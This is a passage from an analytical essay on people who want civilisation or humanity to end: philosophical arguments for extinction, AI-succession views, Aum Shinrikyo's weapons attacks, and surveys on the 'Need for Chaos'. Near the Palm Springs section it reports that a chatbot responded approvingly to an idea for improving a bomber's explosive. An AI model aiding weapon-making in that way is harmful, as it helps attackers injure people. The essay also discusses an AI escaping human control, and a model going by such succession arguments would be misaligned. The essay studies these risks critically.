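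An antinatalist needs to believe two more things to become a pro-mortalist. The first is that the rest of nearly everyone's life will contain more bad than good, so death deprives people of a future they would be better off without. The second is that annihilation is not bad enough in itself to outweigh that benefit. Followers of the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus can reach pro-mortalism more easily. They hold that death is not bad at all for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists to be harmed by it.

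Benatar can resist this argument by insisting that annihilation matters a great deal, though it is hard to say how much it should count. He could also say that life is less bad than he claims, but that would weaken his case against having children. Everyone else can resist the argument more easily, by denying that most lives are as bad as he believes.

Pro-mortalism does not by itself justify killing. It is a claim about what would be good for each person, and many things would be good for people that nobody may force on them. A doctor who knows that an operation would help her patient still needs his consent. To justify killing others, a pro-mortalist would also have to claim that he may impose death on people who refuse it, that he can judge the value of their lives better than they can, and that the attack will not cause more grief and injury than it prevents.

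Killing people to bring about extinction is especially hard for antinatalists to defend. Many of them object to birth because nobody can consent to being born. Someone who holds that view would struggle to justify killing an adult who has refused to die.

Some people go further than Benatar. Efilism, an online movement whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, grew out of the videos of a YouTube user called Inmendham. Its supporters want an end to all sentient life, including animals, and often discuss a "big red button" that would bring it about. The French animal-rights campaigner Marie Huot had a similar wish in 1892, when she told an interviewer that she would blow up the universe, and herself with it, if she ever had the means. Benatar regards such plans as hubris, because the human record gives no reason to trust people to end suffering.

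Efilists share Benatar's concern for all sentient creatures but drop his respect for the interests of those already alive. As a result, they embrace a position close to that of Smart's ruler.

### The good of other species

Other people want humanity to go extinct for the sake of the natural world. They usually draw on biocentrism, the view that living things have value in themselves. Their argument has three premises.

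1. Other species and the places they live in are valuable for their own sake.
2. Humans are destroying them and will go on doing so.
3. The rest of nature would gain more from the end of humanity than humans would lose.

Therefore it would be better if humans died out.

Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, has written that once everyone stops breeding, "Earth's biosphere will be allowed to return to its former glory". Other supporters of human extinction are more hostile. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer". They also quote a 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* that called for research into a disease that would kill only humans, and ended by demanding "Equal Rights for All Other Species".

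If every species has an equal right to exist, humans do too, and wiping them out would violate that right. The argument for extinction works only if humans count for less than other living things, or if the harm they do cancels that right. Calling humans a virus assumes one or the other without giving a reason.

A critic can accept that humans do great damage but doubt that it will go on for ever, because some of the worst harm comes from practices that people could stop. In a survey of farm animals' lives that Knutsson cites, two experts scored the animals' welfare on a scale from –10 to 10. They gave hens in cages –8 and –7, and pigs –2 and –5, but they gave beef cattle 6 and 2 and disagreed widely about chickens raised for meat. These are only two people's judgements, but if they are roughly right, they make a strong case against battery cages, which governments can ban without human extinction.

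Some people who care about wild animals as individuals dispute the premise that nature would gain from human extinction. Many species produce large numbers of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that if the average wild animal's life is worse than nothing, then from the animals' own point of view "the enormous growth and expansion of Homo sapiens has been a good thing". He thinks it plausible, though uncertain, that their lives are that bad.

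A biocentrist can reply that she values thriving forests and the survival of species, whether or not individual animals are happy. Her position is consistent, but it conflicts with the negative utilitarian's. She wants humans gone so that wild nature can spread, and he has reason to fear that spread. Their arguments therefore do not simply add up to a stronger case for extinction. Humans are also the only species that could deflect an asteroid or treat a disease in a wild population, so on either view other animals would lose something if humans disappeared.

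Benatar bases what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "misanthropic argument" partly on humanity's treatment of animals and the environment. He argues that people have a presumptive duty, meaning one that strong enough reasons can override, not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of suffering and death. Because humans are such a species, he concludes that people have a presumptive duty not to have children. The argument judges humanity very harshly, but it recommends contraception as the response.

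### Machine successors

Some people look forward to a world run by machines. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, expects artificial intelligence (AI) to take over from humanity. He set out his reasons in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
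2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build machines that are much more intelligent.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession by AI, or by humans who have enhanced themselves with it, is inevitable.

All four premises are predictions, so a person could accept them all and still dread the outcome. The last is the easiest to doubt, since the most intelligent people seldom run the world today. Sutton gives a separate reason for welcoming the change. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he suggested seeing AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, and wrote that people who see it this way should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He is treating the growth of intelligence as progress. People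 have no reason to agree if they think that the universe has no direction, or that a step forward for the universe could be a disaster for the people in it.

Sutton has not called for anyone's death. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports him as saying that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, that they might eventually become humanity's "successors", and that people should not resist this. In a lecture in Singapore, he argued that centralised control of AI would divide parties who could coexist peacefully, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He seems to have in mind a future in which humans are still alive but no longer in charge. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he told an audience philosophy was only a hobby.

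The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö goes further. In a passage that Knutsson translates, he hopes that wiser, more peaceful and happier beings will replace humanity, and pictures a night sky "where each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". As a traditional utilitarian, he values this future for the happiness in it. Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö defends killing people to bring it about, and suggests that he may mean a slow and peaceful replacement, in which people die at the usual age and have fewer human children.

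Succession can thus mean very different futures. Humans might live on as the less powerful species, choose to have no more children, or merge with their machines. Machines might also kill them, or someone might build a machine to do so. Only a person who would bring about such killing if he could has the motive that matters to the argument for restricting technology. Supporters of succession without this motive can still be dangerous, because they may take risks with AI that people more attached to humanity would refuse.

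Critics ask why anyone should make way for a successor, however impressive. *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that their survival is best for the universe. A commenter called this self-defeating, because the post itself could be read as trying to prove that a future with humans in power would be better. But the argument does not depend on such a proof. A family, for example, may refuse to leave its house even if the people who want it would enjoy it more.

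It is also uncertain whether the successors would be happy, or would feel anything. If they were not conscious, replacing humans with them would leave a universe without happiness, the outcome Tännsjö least wants. If they could suffer, a great many of them might do so. Knutsson fears that an AI that escaped human control would spread through space and create suffering on an enormous scale, and the FAQ raises the same concern. A negative utilitarian therefore has strong reasons to oppose such an AI.

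### From argument to action

Smart thought the conclusion of his own argument absurd. Benatar wants people to stop having children, and Knutsson was defending a theory in a philosophy journal. People who accept negative utilitarianism mostly seem to behave like other people with strong moral views. Ord wrote his essay against the theory after he was surprised to find that some of his friends in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, believed it. There is no sign that those friends wanted to destroy anything.

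Some negative utilitarians nevertheless worry that people might naively try to destroy the world if the theory became more popular. The FAQ says this is "indeed a reason for concern" and recommends promoting the theory only together with the case for cooperation. The worry is reasonable, since a simple argument for destruction can be understood in a minute, while the replies about failed attempts, wild animals and distant civilisations take much longer and are less certain.

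Kallenborn and Ackerman think moral doctrines could matter most in groups. A lone attacker can act for any private reason, but several people who mean to destroy humanity together need a shared belief, and few beliefs support that goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman count strong negative utilitarianism among the three most plausible, because it could make mass killing look noble. In 2023, however, they knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted it as a platform. A later, partial exception is the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 and left behind writings in favour of pro-mortalism, a closely related doctrine.

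Even when an attacker clearly states his beliefs, it is uncertain how much they contributed to the attack. Someone who already hates being alive may look for a philosophy that agrees with him, in which case he would have been dangerous without it. He might still turn his despair against other people because the philosophy convinced him that they would be better off dead. Almost no one who reads Smart or Benatar does this, which suggests that the arguments seldom move a person who has no other reason to kill.

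## People and groups who set out to end civilisation

Very few people who wanted civilisation to end have tried to end it, and most of those who tried had almost no means of doing so. The main exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that started as a yoga class in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars and a team of trained scientists.

### How Aum Shinrikyo turned to the apocalypse

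Much of what outsiders know about Aum's inner workings comes from prison interviews that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began in 2008. *オウム真理教* (2012), the expanded Japanese edition of a report by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, traces the cult back to Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist with very poor sight who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. Within about a year he was claiming a mission to save the world. He later took the name Shoko Asahara.

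In his early sermons, Asahara told followers not to kill. He said a catastrophe was coming, but Aum could prevent it if at least 30,000 people reached enlightenment and gave up their families and possessions to live as monks and nuns. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 members, of whom only 390 had become monks or nuns. He had already lowered his aim in August 1988, when he began teaching that Aum would save only its own people.

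According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first said that he and his followers would avert the apocalypse. He later said that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it by attacking.

Aum's violence began with an accident in September 1988, when a follower drowned during a training exercise. Aum was applying for legal recognition as a religion, which would bring tax breaks and some protection from the state, so Asahara had senior members burn the body in secret. Shuji Taguchi, a friend of the dead man, had seen what happened, and the following February he decided to leave. Asahara feared that Taguchi would go to the police and ordered five men to kill him.

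In a sermon that April, Asahara explained why such a killing could be right. He used the word *poa*, which, according to Fair Observer, he had borrowed from Tibetan Buddhism. There it referred to rituals that an advanced practitioner could perform to help someone at death. In Asahara's version, an enlightened person could kill someone who was building up bad karma, saving the victim from hell and securing him a better rebirth. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates this teaching earlier, to about September 1988, when Asahara had begun beating reluctant disciples. On either date, the teaching developed alongside the violence it excused, so it probably did more to make killing easier than to start it.

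In November 1989, six members of Aum Shinrikyo murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of the group's followers, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. When the killers returned, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, told them that they had done the family good, because the victims would be reborn in a higher world.

According to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara had decided earlier that year to hasten Armageddon instead of waiting for it. But a parliamentary election was coming, and he thought he might take control of Japan without attacking anyone. If the voters rejected him, he would treat it as a sign from God that the destruction should go ahead. Aum put up 25 candidates in February 1990 and spent about $7 million. Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly 500,000, and no Aum candidate won a seat. A few weeks later he preached that Freemasons and Jews were conspiring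 to rule the world and crush Aum, and that disaster would soon strike the public. The idea that unenlightened people were worthless spread through the cult.

Bleek thinks this election defeat probably turned Aum from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. The order of events suggests a slightly different reading, because Asahara had already chosen destruction, at least as a fallback, and his followers had already killed four people. The defeat may have removed the last alternative he was willing to try.

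Asahara wanted to destroy civilisation, but not to kill everyone. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a short article by Kallenborn and Ackerman, describes his aim as a cataclysmic war between the United States and the Soviet Union, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Aum taught that people with good karma, and those under the cult's protection, would survive it. Few people who wanted to destroy civilisation have had resources like his.

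### The scientists

Many of the cult's recruits came from universities where Asahara had lectured. Six men formed the core of its scientific leadership. Hideo Murai had studied X-rays from space and worked for a steel company. Seiichi Endo had done graduate research on viruses, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor. The other two were a telecommunications graduate who had spent a month at Japan's space agency and an engineer who had planned golf courses and housing estates.

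None of them seems to have joined in order to hurt anyone. Murai was bored with his job and liked what he read in Aum's books about yoga and psychic powers. Nakagawa had been slipping into altered states of consciousness and wanted somebody to explain them. At his first session, Tsuchiya was holding a yoga pose in front of a photograph of Asahara when he felt himself leave his body.

Aum also recruited in Russia, where most of its members were disaffected university students. According to a 1995 US Senate staff report, a Russian newspaper claimed to have seen Aum's application forms. Applicants had to choose which of 24 fields they wished to pursue, and physics, chemistry and biology were reportedly the most popular choices. Russian journalists took this as a sign that Aum was deliberately looking for scientists, though it may only show which students found the cult appealing.

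Nakagawa's case shows most clearly how such people became killers. He took part in the Sakamoto murders less than three months after becoming a monk, and was anxious and depressed afterwards. Asahara had him shut in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night for a month. Nakagawa told Danzig that he came out mentally stable and with his trust in Asahara established. He replied "Unfortunately, no" when asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him.

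Another member, Toshihiro Ouchi, testified at his own trial that Asahara always assigned each crime to several people. They kept watch on each other, and each assumed that somebody else would object if they were doing wrong. Danzig told VICE that the cult's isolation left members with no independent standard for judging their actions, and that violence can strengthen people's commitment to a group.

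Only about a dozen people carried out the attacks and murders. Bleek writes that ordinary members helped, for example by working in the weapons buildings, but often didn't know what the work was for. After each crime, members of the inner circle found it easier to commit another and harder to leave.

### The attacks

After the election, Asahara ordered his scientists to obtain a bacterial toxin that is one of the most powerful poisons known. In the spring of 1990 his followers sprayed what they had made from trucks near two American naval bases, Tokyo's main international airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Meanwhile, Asahara urged every member who could travel to attend a three-day seminar on Ishigaki, an island far to the south-west, to escape a coming disaster, and about 1,000 people went.

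The seminar is some of the best evidence of what Asahara intended. He seems to have expected a great many deaths, since he had little reason to move his followers out of the way if he only wanted to frighten the government or impress them with talk of doom. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attack.

That autumn the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Asahara revived the biological work in 1992, apparently on a whim. In 1993 members released anthrax from the roof of an Aum building in a residential neighbourhood, but it was a strain that vets use in vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Rosenau noted in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons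 Program* (2001) that the cult failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass killing despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation.

Other projects never came close to working. Aum's leaders were interested in guns that would turn people into atoms and in miles-wide mirrors that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Several members went to Serbia to read the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla, hoping to learn how to cause earthquakes. The cult also bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Danzig told VICE that its members' ideas about nuclear weapons were "somewhat fantastical". These schemes suggest that Asahara was looking for destruction on the largest scale he could imagine, though they are weak evidence of what Aum could do.

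The chemical weapons did work. On 20 March 1995, five Aum members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. Sarin killed 20 people in total, including those who died in an earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the findings of Danzig's team. Police raided Aum's premises two days after the subway attack and later arrested Asahara, and many members left.

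Danzig and colleagues think the police were far too soft on Aum, but that even occasional investigations, or the expectation of one, seriously disrupted the cult's weapons work. Nakagawa, who had been close to the chemists, believed the cult would have been mass-producing sarin if it had had a few more years. But he was in prison by then, looking back at something that never happened.

### R.I.S.E.

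Aum had thousands of members, but R.I.S.E., which formed in Chicago in the early 1970s, was little more than two young men, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, and the people they hoped to recruit. The two men wanted to kill everyone except a small group of people who cared about nature, who would start again.

According to the journalist Brendan Koerner, each recruit would choose a partner of the opposite sex, and Schwandner expected the group to grow to eight couples. They pictured everyone born afterwards descending from those sixteen people.

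The plot fell apart before they could carry it out, and the pair fled to Cuba, where they spent a miserable time in prison. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment, but Schwandner appears to have died before he could return. Although Koerner understandably puts the affair down to "youthful idiocy", Schwandner and Pera did more than talk. They had an aim, were looking for members, and had decided who would live. Their arrangements for the survivors also make it unlikely that they were speaking figuratively about killing everyone else.

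### Opponents of industry and of the human species

Ted Kaczynski was more successful as a killer but had a more limited goal. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. He worked alone, and the FBI caught him in 1996 after his brother recognised his ideas in a manifesto that newspapers had published.

In a passage of his manifesto that Torres quotes, Kaczynski called for a revolution that might or might not be violent and might take several decades. It would overthrow "the economic and technological basis of the present society" and leave governments alone. Torres sums up the goal in the slogan "Back to the Pleistocene", the age when all humans were hunter-gatherers. Kaczynski didn't want the species to die out, but billions of people depend on modern farming and transport for their food. A sudden collapse of industry would have killed a large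 share of them whatever he intended, and by Bostrom's measure that would have been the devastation of civilisation.

James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel in 2010, also wanted to "reverse human civilization", though his immediate demand was that the channel change its programmes. He had a gun and explosives. After several hours of negotiation he pointed the gun at a hostage, and police snipers shot him dead.

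The Gaia Liberation Front wanted humans to go extinct. Its manifesto calls them an "alien species" that must be removed from the planet, but nobody has linked the group to an attack. The manifesto doesn't show how many people belonged to the group, whether they had money or equipment, or whether they would have acted if they could.

The 1989 article in the *Earth First! Journal* calling for a virus that would kill only humans is even harder to interpret. It called humans "Homo shiticus" and warned that a less selective virus would be "just another technological fix", a phrase environmentalists use to mock engineers. The author may have been serious, joking, or too angry to care which. Police would have good reason to keep the article on file, though it would hardly justify an arrest.

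### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and set it off. The explosion killed him and injured four others, destroyed the clinic's building and damaged property several streets away.

In one of the recordings he left, Bartkus said "I would be considered a pro-mortalist" and that death should come sooner rather than later in life, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) quotes him as calling himself "anti-life" and describing fertility treatment as the epitome of "pro-life ideology". When the OPB article appeared that June, investigators had not said why he chose that clinic or whether he had meant to die.

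The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* reports that prosecutors accuse Daniel Park, aged 32, of helping Bartkus. According to an FBI affidavit, Park shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him large amounts of a chemical for making explosives, and stayed with him for two weeks while they ran "experiments" in a garage. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Poland deported him to the United States. All of these claims are allegations from a criminal complaint.

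The Justice Department says records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus used it to research explosives a few days before Park arrived. The New York Times reports that both men consulted the chatbot, and that it once responded approvingly to an idea for improving the explosive. Neither account shows how much the chatbot helped. Prosecutors say the men planned the attack for more than a year and that Park began buying the chemical in 2022, so they did not rely on a chatbot alone, and they built a familiar kind of bomb.

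Park is also one of the few people known to have answered something like Torres's doomsday-button question before he had any reason to hide his views. In April 2025 somebody asked him on social media whether he would press a button that would wipe out a tribe and "speed up the process of extinction of life on Earth", and he answered "Yes". Many people who write such things online never hurt anyone, but if the allegations are true, Park had already put much money and effort into the killing of strangers.

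Bartkus is very unlikely to have expected that destroying one clinic would reduce the world's population. He attacked a symbol, as terrorists often do. His recordings make it plausible that he would have used a much more powerful weapon if he had had one, but they don't prove it. He spoke of people dying sooner, and he never had to decide whether to kill everyone.

The FBI uses the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society at large and a desire to make it collapse by spreading chaos. Such people want civilisation to end but don't necessarily want anything to replace it. Bartkus does not fit this category neatly. Officials spoke of his "nihilistic ideations", and ASIS International reports that the FBI found both nihilistic and anti-natalist views in his writings. But in his anti-natalist writings he argued that having children exposes more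 people to suffering and death, which is a claim about what would be good for people. An investigator who looked only for hatred might miss someone who believed he was helping others.

### Why groups need a doctrine

If prosecutors are right, Bartkus and Park worked together because they believed the same thing. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that groups seeking to destroy humanity almost always need a shared belief, though lone attackers may not be driven by belief. The usual reasons for joining a violent group are unlikely to be enough. A man might join an ordinary terrorist cell because his brother is in it, he loves a member, or he enjoys danger, but few people would accept the death of everyone they know for such reasons.

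The need for a shared belief matters because Kallenborn and Ackerman also think a lone person would find it much harder than a small group to do harm on that scale. If they are right, most people who want humanity dead are cut off from the collaborators they would need.

Kallenborn and Ackerman name three doctrines that could plausibly unite such a group. The first is "cathartic utopianism", the belief that the present world is corrupt and must end so that a better one can begin. It appears in extreme readings of most major religions, in new religious movements like Aum, and in groups that expect aliens to rescue them. Some believers think a chosen few will live to rebuild the world, while others accept physical death for everyone but trust that something immortal will survive.

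One of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples is the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an armed far-right Christian group in Arkansas that surrendered to federal agents in 1985. Another is Heaven's Gate, whose members believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft was following a comet to collect them. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves. The group fits the category only because of its beliefs, since it never tried to destroy civilisation itself.

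Terrorism researchers worry about apocalyptic believers because the usual restraints on violence may not work on them. Two such researchers, Jessica Stern and J. M. Berger, whom Torres quotes, argue that these groups don't fear offending their supporters because they think they are fighting the final battle. Torres also reports Mark Juergensmeyer's view that people are more likely to think this way when their identity is under threat, when they cannot bear the thought of losing, and when they see no ordinary means of winning. Aum in 1990 fits this fairly well, since families and journalists were attacking it and voters had just ridiculed it.

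It is easy to count too many groups as wanting to end civilisation. In one 2016 article, Torres listed Islamic State among movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", because its members expected a last battle at the Syrian town of Dabiq, followed by the Antichrist and the return of Jesus. In another that year, Torres wrote that weapons of total destruction would get in the way of the group's plan to control the Middle East. The group's leaders may have held both ideas, but they spent their time conquering and taxing territory, which suggests that they expected to need it.

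The second doctrine is extreme environmentalism, which holds that humanity, or at least its civilisation, must end so that the rest of nature can flourish. R.I.S.E., the Gaia Liberation Front and Kaczynski all drew on some form of it. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, which argues for extinction from moral philosophy rather than from religion or the defence of nature. Asahara promised his followers that they would survive, and Schwandner promised his a partner and a new world, but a group that meant to end all suffering by ending all life could promise its members only that they would die with everybody else. This may partly explain why Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members.

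Aum's history makes the rule about shared doctrine look less strict. Its scientists shared a religion but had joined it for other reasons, and several of them killed because Asahara told them to and because they were already accomplices. The people who staffed its weapons buildings often didn't know what they were making. A group may therefore need only one person who wants the world to end, if the others will obey him and he can keep most of them ignorant. But Danzig and colleagues found that keeping the weapons work to a small inner circle cut it off from skills it badly needed.

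### Gaps in the record

Aum's attacks of 1990 failed so completely that nobody noticed them. They came to light because the cult later attacked the subway, and the police arrested people who could describe the earlier attempts. If Aum had broken up in 1991, its attempt to poison much of Tokyo would probably have remained secret. Other groups may have tried something similar, failed and given up unnoticed. People who would have killed millions but lacked the means have also left no trace, unless they wrote down their intentions. The known cases come mostly from Japan and the United States, and they over-represent people who published manifestos or ended up in court.

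Even the best-documented case rests on imperfect evidence. Danzig's team could talk to prisoners for at most an hour at a time, without recording them, and partly through translation. Many were on death row, and Endo, who had run the biological programme, refused to speak to the team. The team believed that most of the others were honest but warned that they had forgotten things and saw events from their own point of view. Earlier accounts were less reliable. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) describes the literature on the subject as "the serial propagation of misinformation", in which writers passed on one another's errors.

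People may exaggerate their intentions in a manifesto or play them down in prison, so their actions are usually better evidence. Actions are most convincing when they require some sacrifice and are not meant for an audience, as when Asahara sent his followers to an island.

The number of people killed in an attack is also a poor guide to what the attackers intended. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, but Torres notes that they had also placed bombs in a cafeteria with 488 students, and the bombs failed. They wanted a massacre as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

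Still, none of these people came anywhere near their larger goals. Aum killed 20 people with sarin and murdered others one or a few at a time. R.I.S.E. and the Gaia Liberation Front are not known to have killed anyone, and at Palm Springs only the bomber died. The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, an apocalyptic sect in Uganda, killed far more people than Aum did, though it is not known to have planned to destroy the world. In 2000 it killed 778 people, about one in every eight million then alive, after a prophecy of the end had failed and its members had grown restless.

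## How common the wish is

Historians and police know of only a few dozen people who tried to end civilisation or wrote that they wanted to. The argument for restricting dangerous technology depends on the motive rate, which is the share of all people, known or unknown, who would end civilisation if they could. In a world of eight billion people, a motive rate of one in a thousand would mean eight million such people, and a rate of one in a billion would mean eight.

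Nobody seems to have measured how common the wish to destroy civilisation is. When a reader asked David Althaus, who has written about the danger from malevolent leaders, whether anyone had tried to count omnicidal people, he replied that he knew of no quantitative estimates. He was more interested in people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who would not have wanted to destroy the world but would have been bad for it anyway, and he thought there were probably far more of them. He had run a few small surveys on related attitudes, such as sadism and an extreme desire to punish, and said he might publish them. No estimate appears to have come out since, so anyone who wants a figure has to work from surveys of milder attitudes and counts of smaller crimes.

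### The Need for Chaos

The most relevant surveys began as research on political rumours. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux wanted to know why some people share vicious rumours about politicians of every party, including their own. They suspected that these people hoped to bring down the political order and gain status in whatever replaced it. They called this attitude the "Need for Chaos" and wrote a set of statements to measure it.

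Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, reported eight surveys of 10,921 Americans from February 2018 to February 2022. In the first survey, they tested 11 statements on about 1,000 adults and kept the seven that seemed to measure a single attitude. Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The average total score in that survey, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17. Most people scored near the bottom, and a small minority agreed with many of the statements.

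A high average could come from different mixtures of answers, so a larger team looked for distinct types of chaos-seeker. *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 5,000 people in the United States, 5,105 in Britain and a little over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. The team used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups. The table gives each group's average answer on the seven-point scale, with the statements shortened.

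| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy it when natural disasters hit other countries | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasise about a disaster killing most people so that a few can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| I think of our institutions, "just let them all burn" | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
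| Our social institutions are beyond repair and we must start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| I need chaos because life is boring without it | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |

Between 60 and 70 per cent of people in each country belonged to the Low Chaos group. The Rebuilders made up 8 per cent of Canadians, 10 per cent of Americans, 11 per cent of Australians and 13 per cent of Britons. They disliked existing institutions but had little desire for destruction for its own sake. In Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux described them as people who want society to start over but "don't want to hurt people". The name "Rebuilders" may make them sound more drastic than they are, since their average answer on burning society to the ground was just below the midpoint of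 4, and their average on the fantasy about humanity was lower.

The High Chaos group agreed with every statement, and most strongly with the one about beautiful things. It made up 3 per cent of the British sample, 5 per cent of the American, 8 per cent of the Australian and 10 per cent of the Canadian. Arceneaux and colleagues describe its members as nihilists who look out only for themselves. Members also rated themselves more likely than others to join an illegal protest, by nearly three points on an 11-point scale in the United States and about one point in Britain.

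If those answers were sincere, about 13 million American adults would enjoy foreign disasters and fantasise about the death of most of humanity. Hardly anyone tries to make it happen, so either the fantasy almost never leads to action, or many respondents didn't mean what they said.

The second statement in the table is the one most closely related to the end of civilisation. A University of Delaware team used it again, with three others from the list, in a survey of 1,600 Americans that YouGov ran between 27 February and 5 March 2025. Dannagal Young and Arceneaux described the results in an article republished by Asia Times. For each of the four statements, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents agreed strongly or somewhat, but the article gives no separate figure for the one about humanity.

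A separate figure would still be hard to interpret. The statement is about a fantasy in which a natural disaster does the killing. Some people also survive to start again, as in the plans of RISE, and the respondent may well expect to be one of them. Someone could agree because they had watched a lot of disaster films, and a person who wanted every human dead could honestly disagree because the fantasy includes survivors.

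The share of chaos-seekers may also change with circumstances. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* treats the need for chaos as a mindset that arises when people with certain personalities face certain conditions. Petersen and colleagues found it mainly among people who crave dominance and feel they are losing status. In Darrach's *Chaos Theory* (2020), Arceneaux describes an experiment in which people played a computer game of catch and the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Their need-for-chaos scores rose a little. If being left out of a game can affect the answers, a recession or a lost war might affect them much more, so the share measured in one year may not hold in the next.

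### Agreeing and failing to disagree

Early reports of this research made the wish for destruction look very common. The team had surveyed 5,157 people in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark, and Darrach reported that 40 per cent "did not disagree" with letting political and social institutions burn. That figure includes everyone who chose the middle of the scale, which people may do because they have no opinion, partly agree, find the statement silly or want to finish the questionnaire.

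Other pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with the same statement. In a 2024 survey covered by MPR News (2024), about two in ten Americans agreed, rising to nearly three in ten among Hispanic Americans. Researchers at Penn State found agreement among 31 per cent of people who had recently been to a protest or rally. The surveys used different samples in different years, but most of the gap between a fifth and two-fifths probably comes from people without a strong view either way.

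A poll by the company Verasight allows the comparison within a single sample. Its staff asked 1,000 American adults in early 2025 whether American society should be burned to the ground. According to Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down*, 4 per cent strongly agreed, 14 per cent agreed at least somewhat, and another 18 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. A journalist could therefore report that 4, 14 or 31 per cent of Americans would burn society down or wouldn't object, and each figure would be an accurate count of something. (The last is 31 rather than 32 because of rounding.)

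Small changes to a question can matter as much as the choice of which answers to count. Verasight's *A slim majority reject tearing down U.S. institutions to start over* reports that 23 per cent of people in the same poll agreed that the country's social institutions were beyond fixing and should be torn down. Six weeks later, the company asked another 1,000 people the question with slightly different wording and a different set of possible answers. *About as many Americans reject tearing down failing institutions as back it* reports that 34 per cent agreed. Some Americans may have changed their minds that spring, but it seems unlikely that opinion really shifted by 11 percentage points in six weeks.

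Most of these statements can also be read figuratively. Someone who says that society should be burned to the ground may be angry about his rent, and would probably be horrified if he were given the means to destroy it.

### Careless answers and jokes

In any survey, a few people click without reading the questions, and others give outrageous answers for fun. These answers barely change the result when an attitude is common. Suppose 2 per cent of respondents answer carelessly and half of those tick "yes". If 30 per cent of the population really hold the view, the survey result will be 30.4 per cent.

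The same few people can ruin a survey about something rare. If only 1 per cent of the population hold the view, the survey will find nearly 2 per cent, and about half of those who said yes won't have meant it. If one person in a million holds it, the survey will find 1.0001 per cent. There will be about 10,000 false answers for every true one, and the result will look the same as if nobody held the view at all. The general formula is

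observed share = (1 − c) × t + c × y

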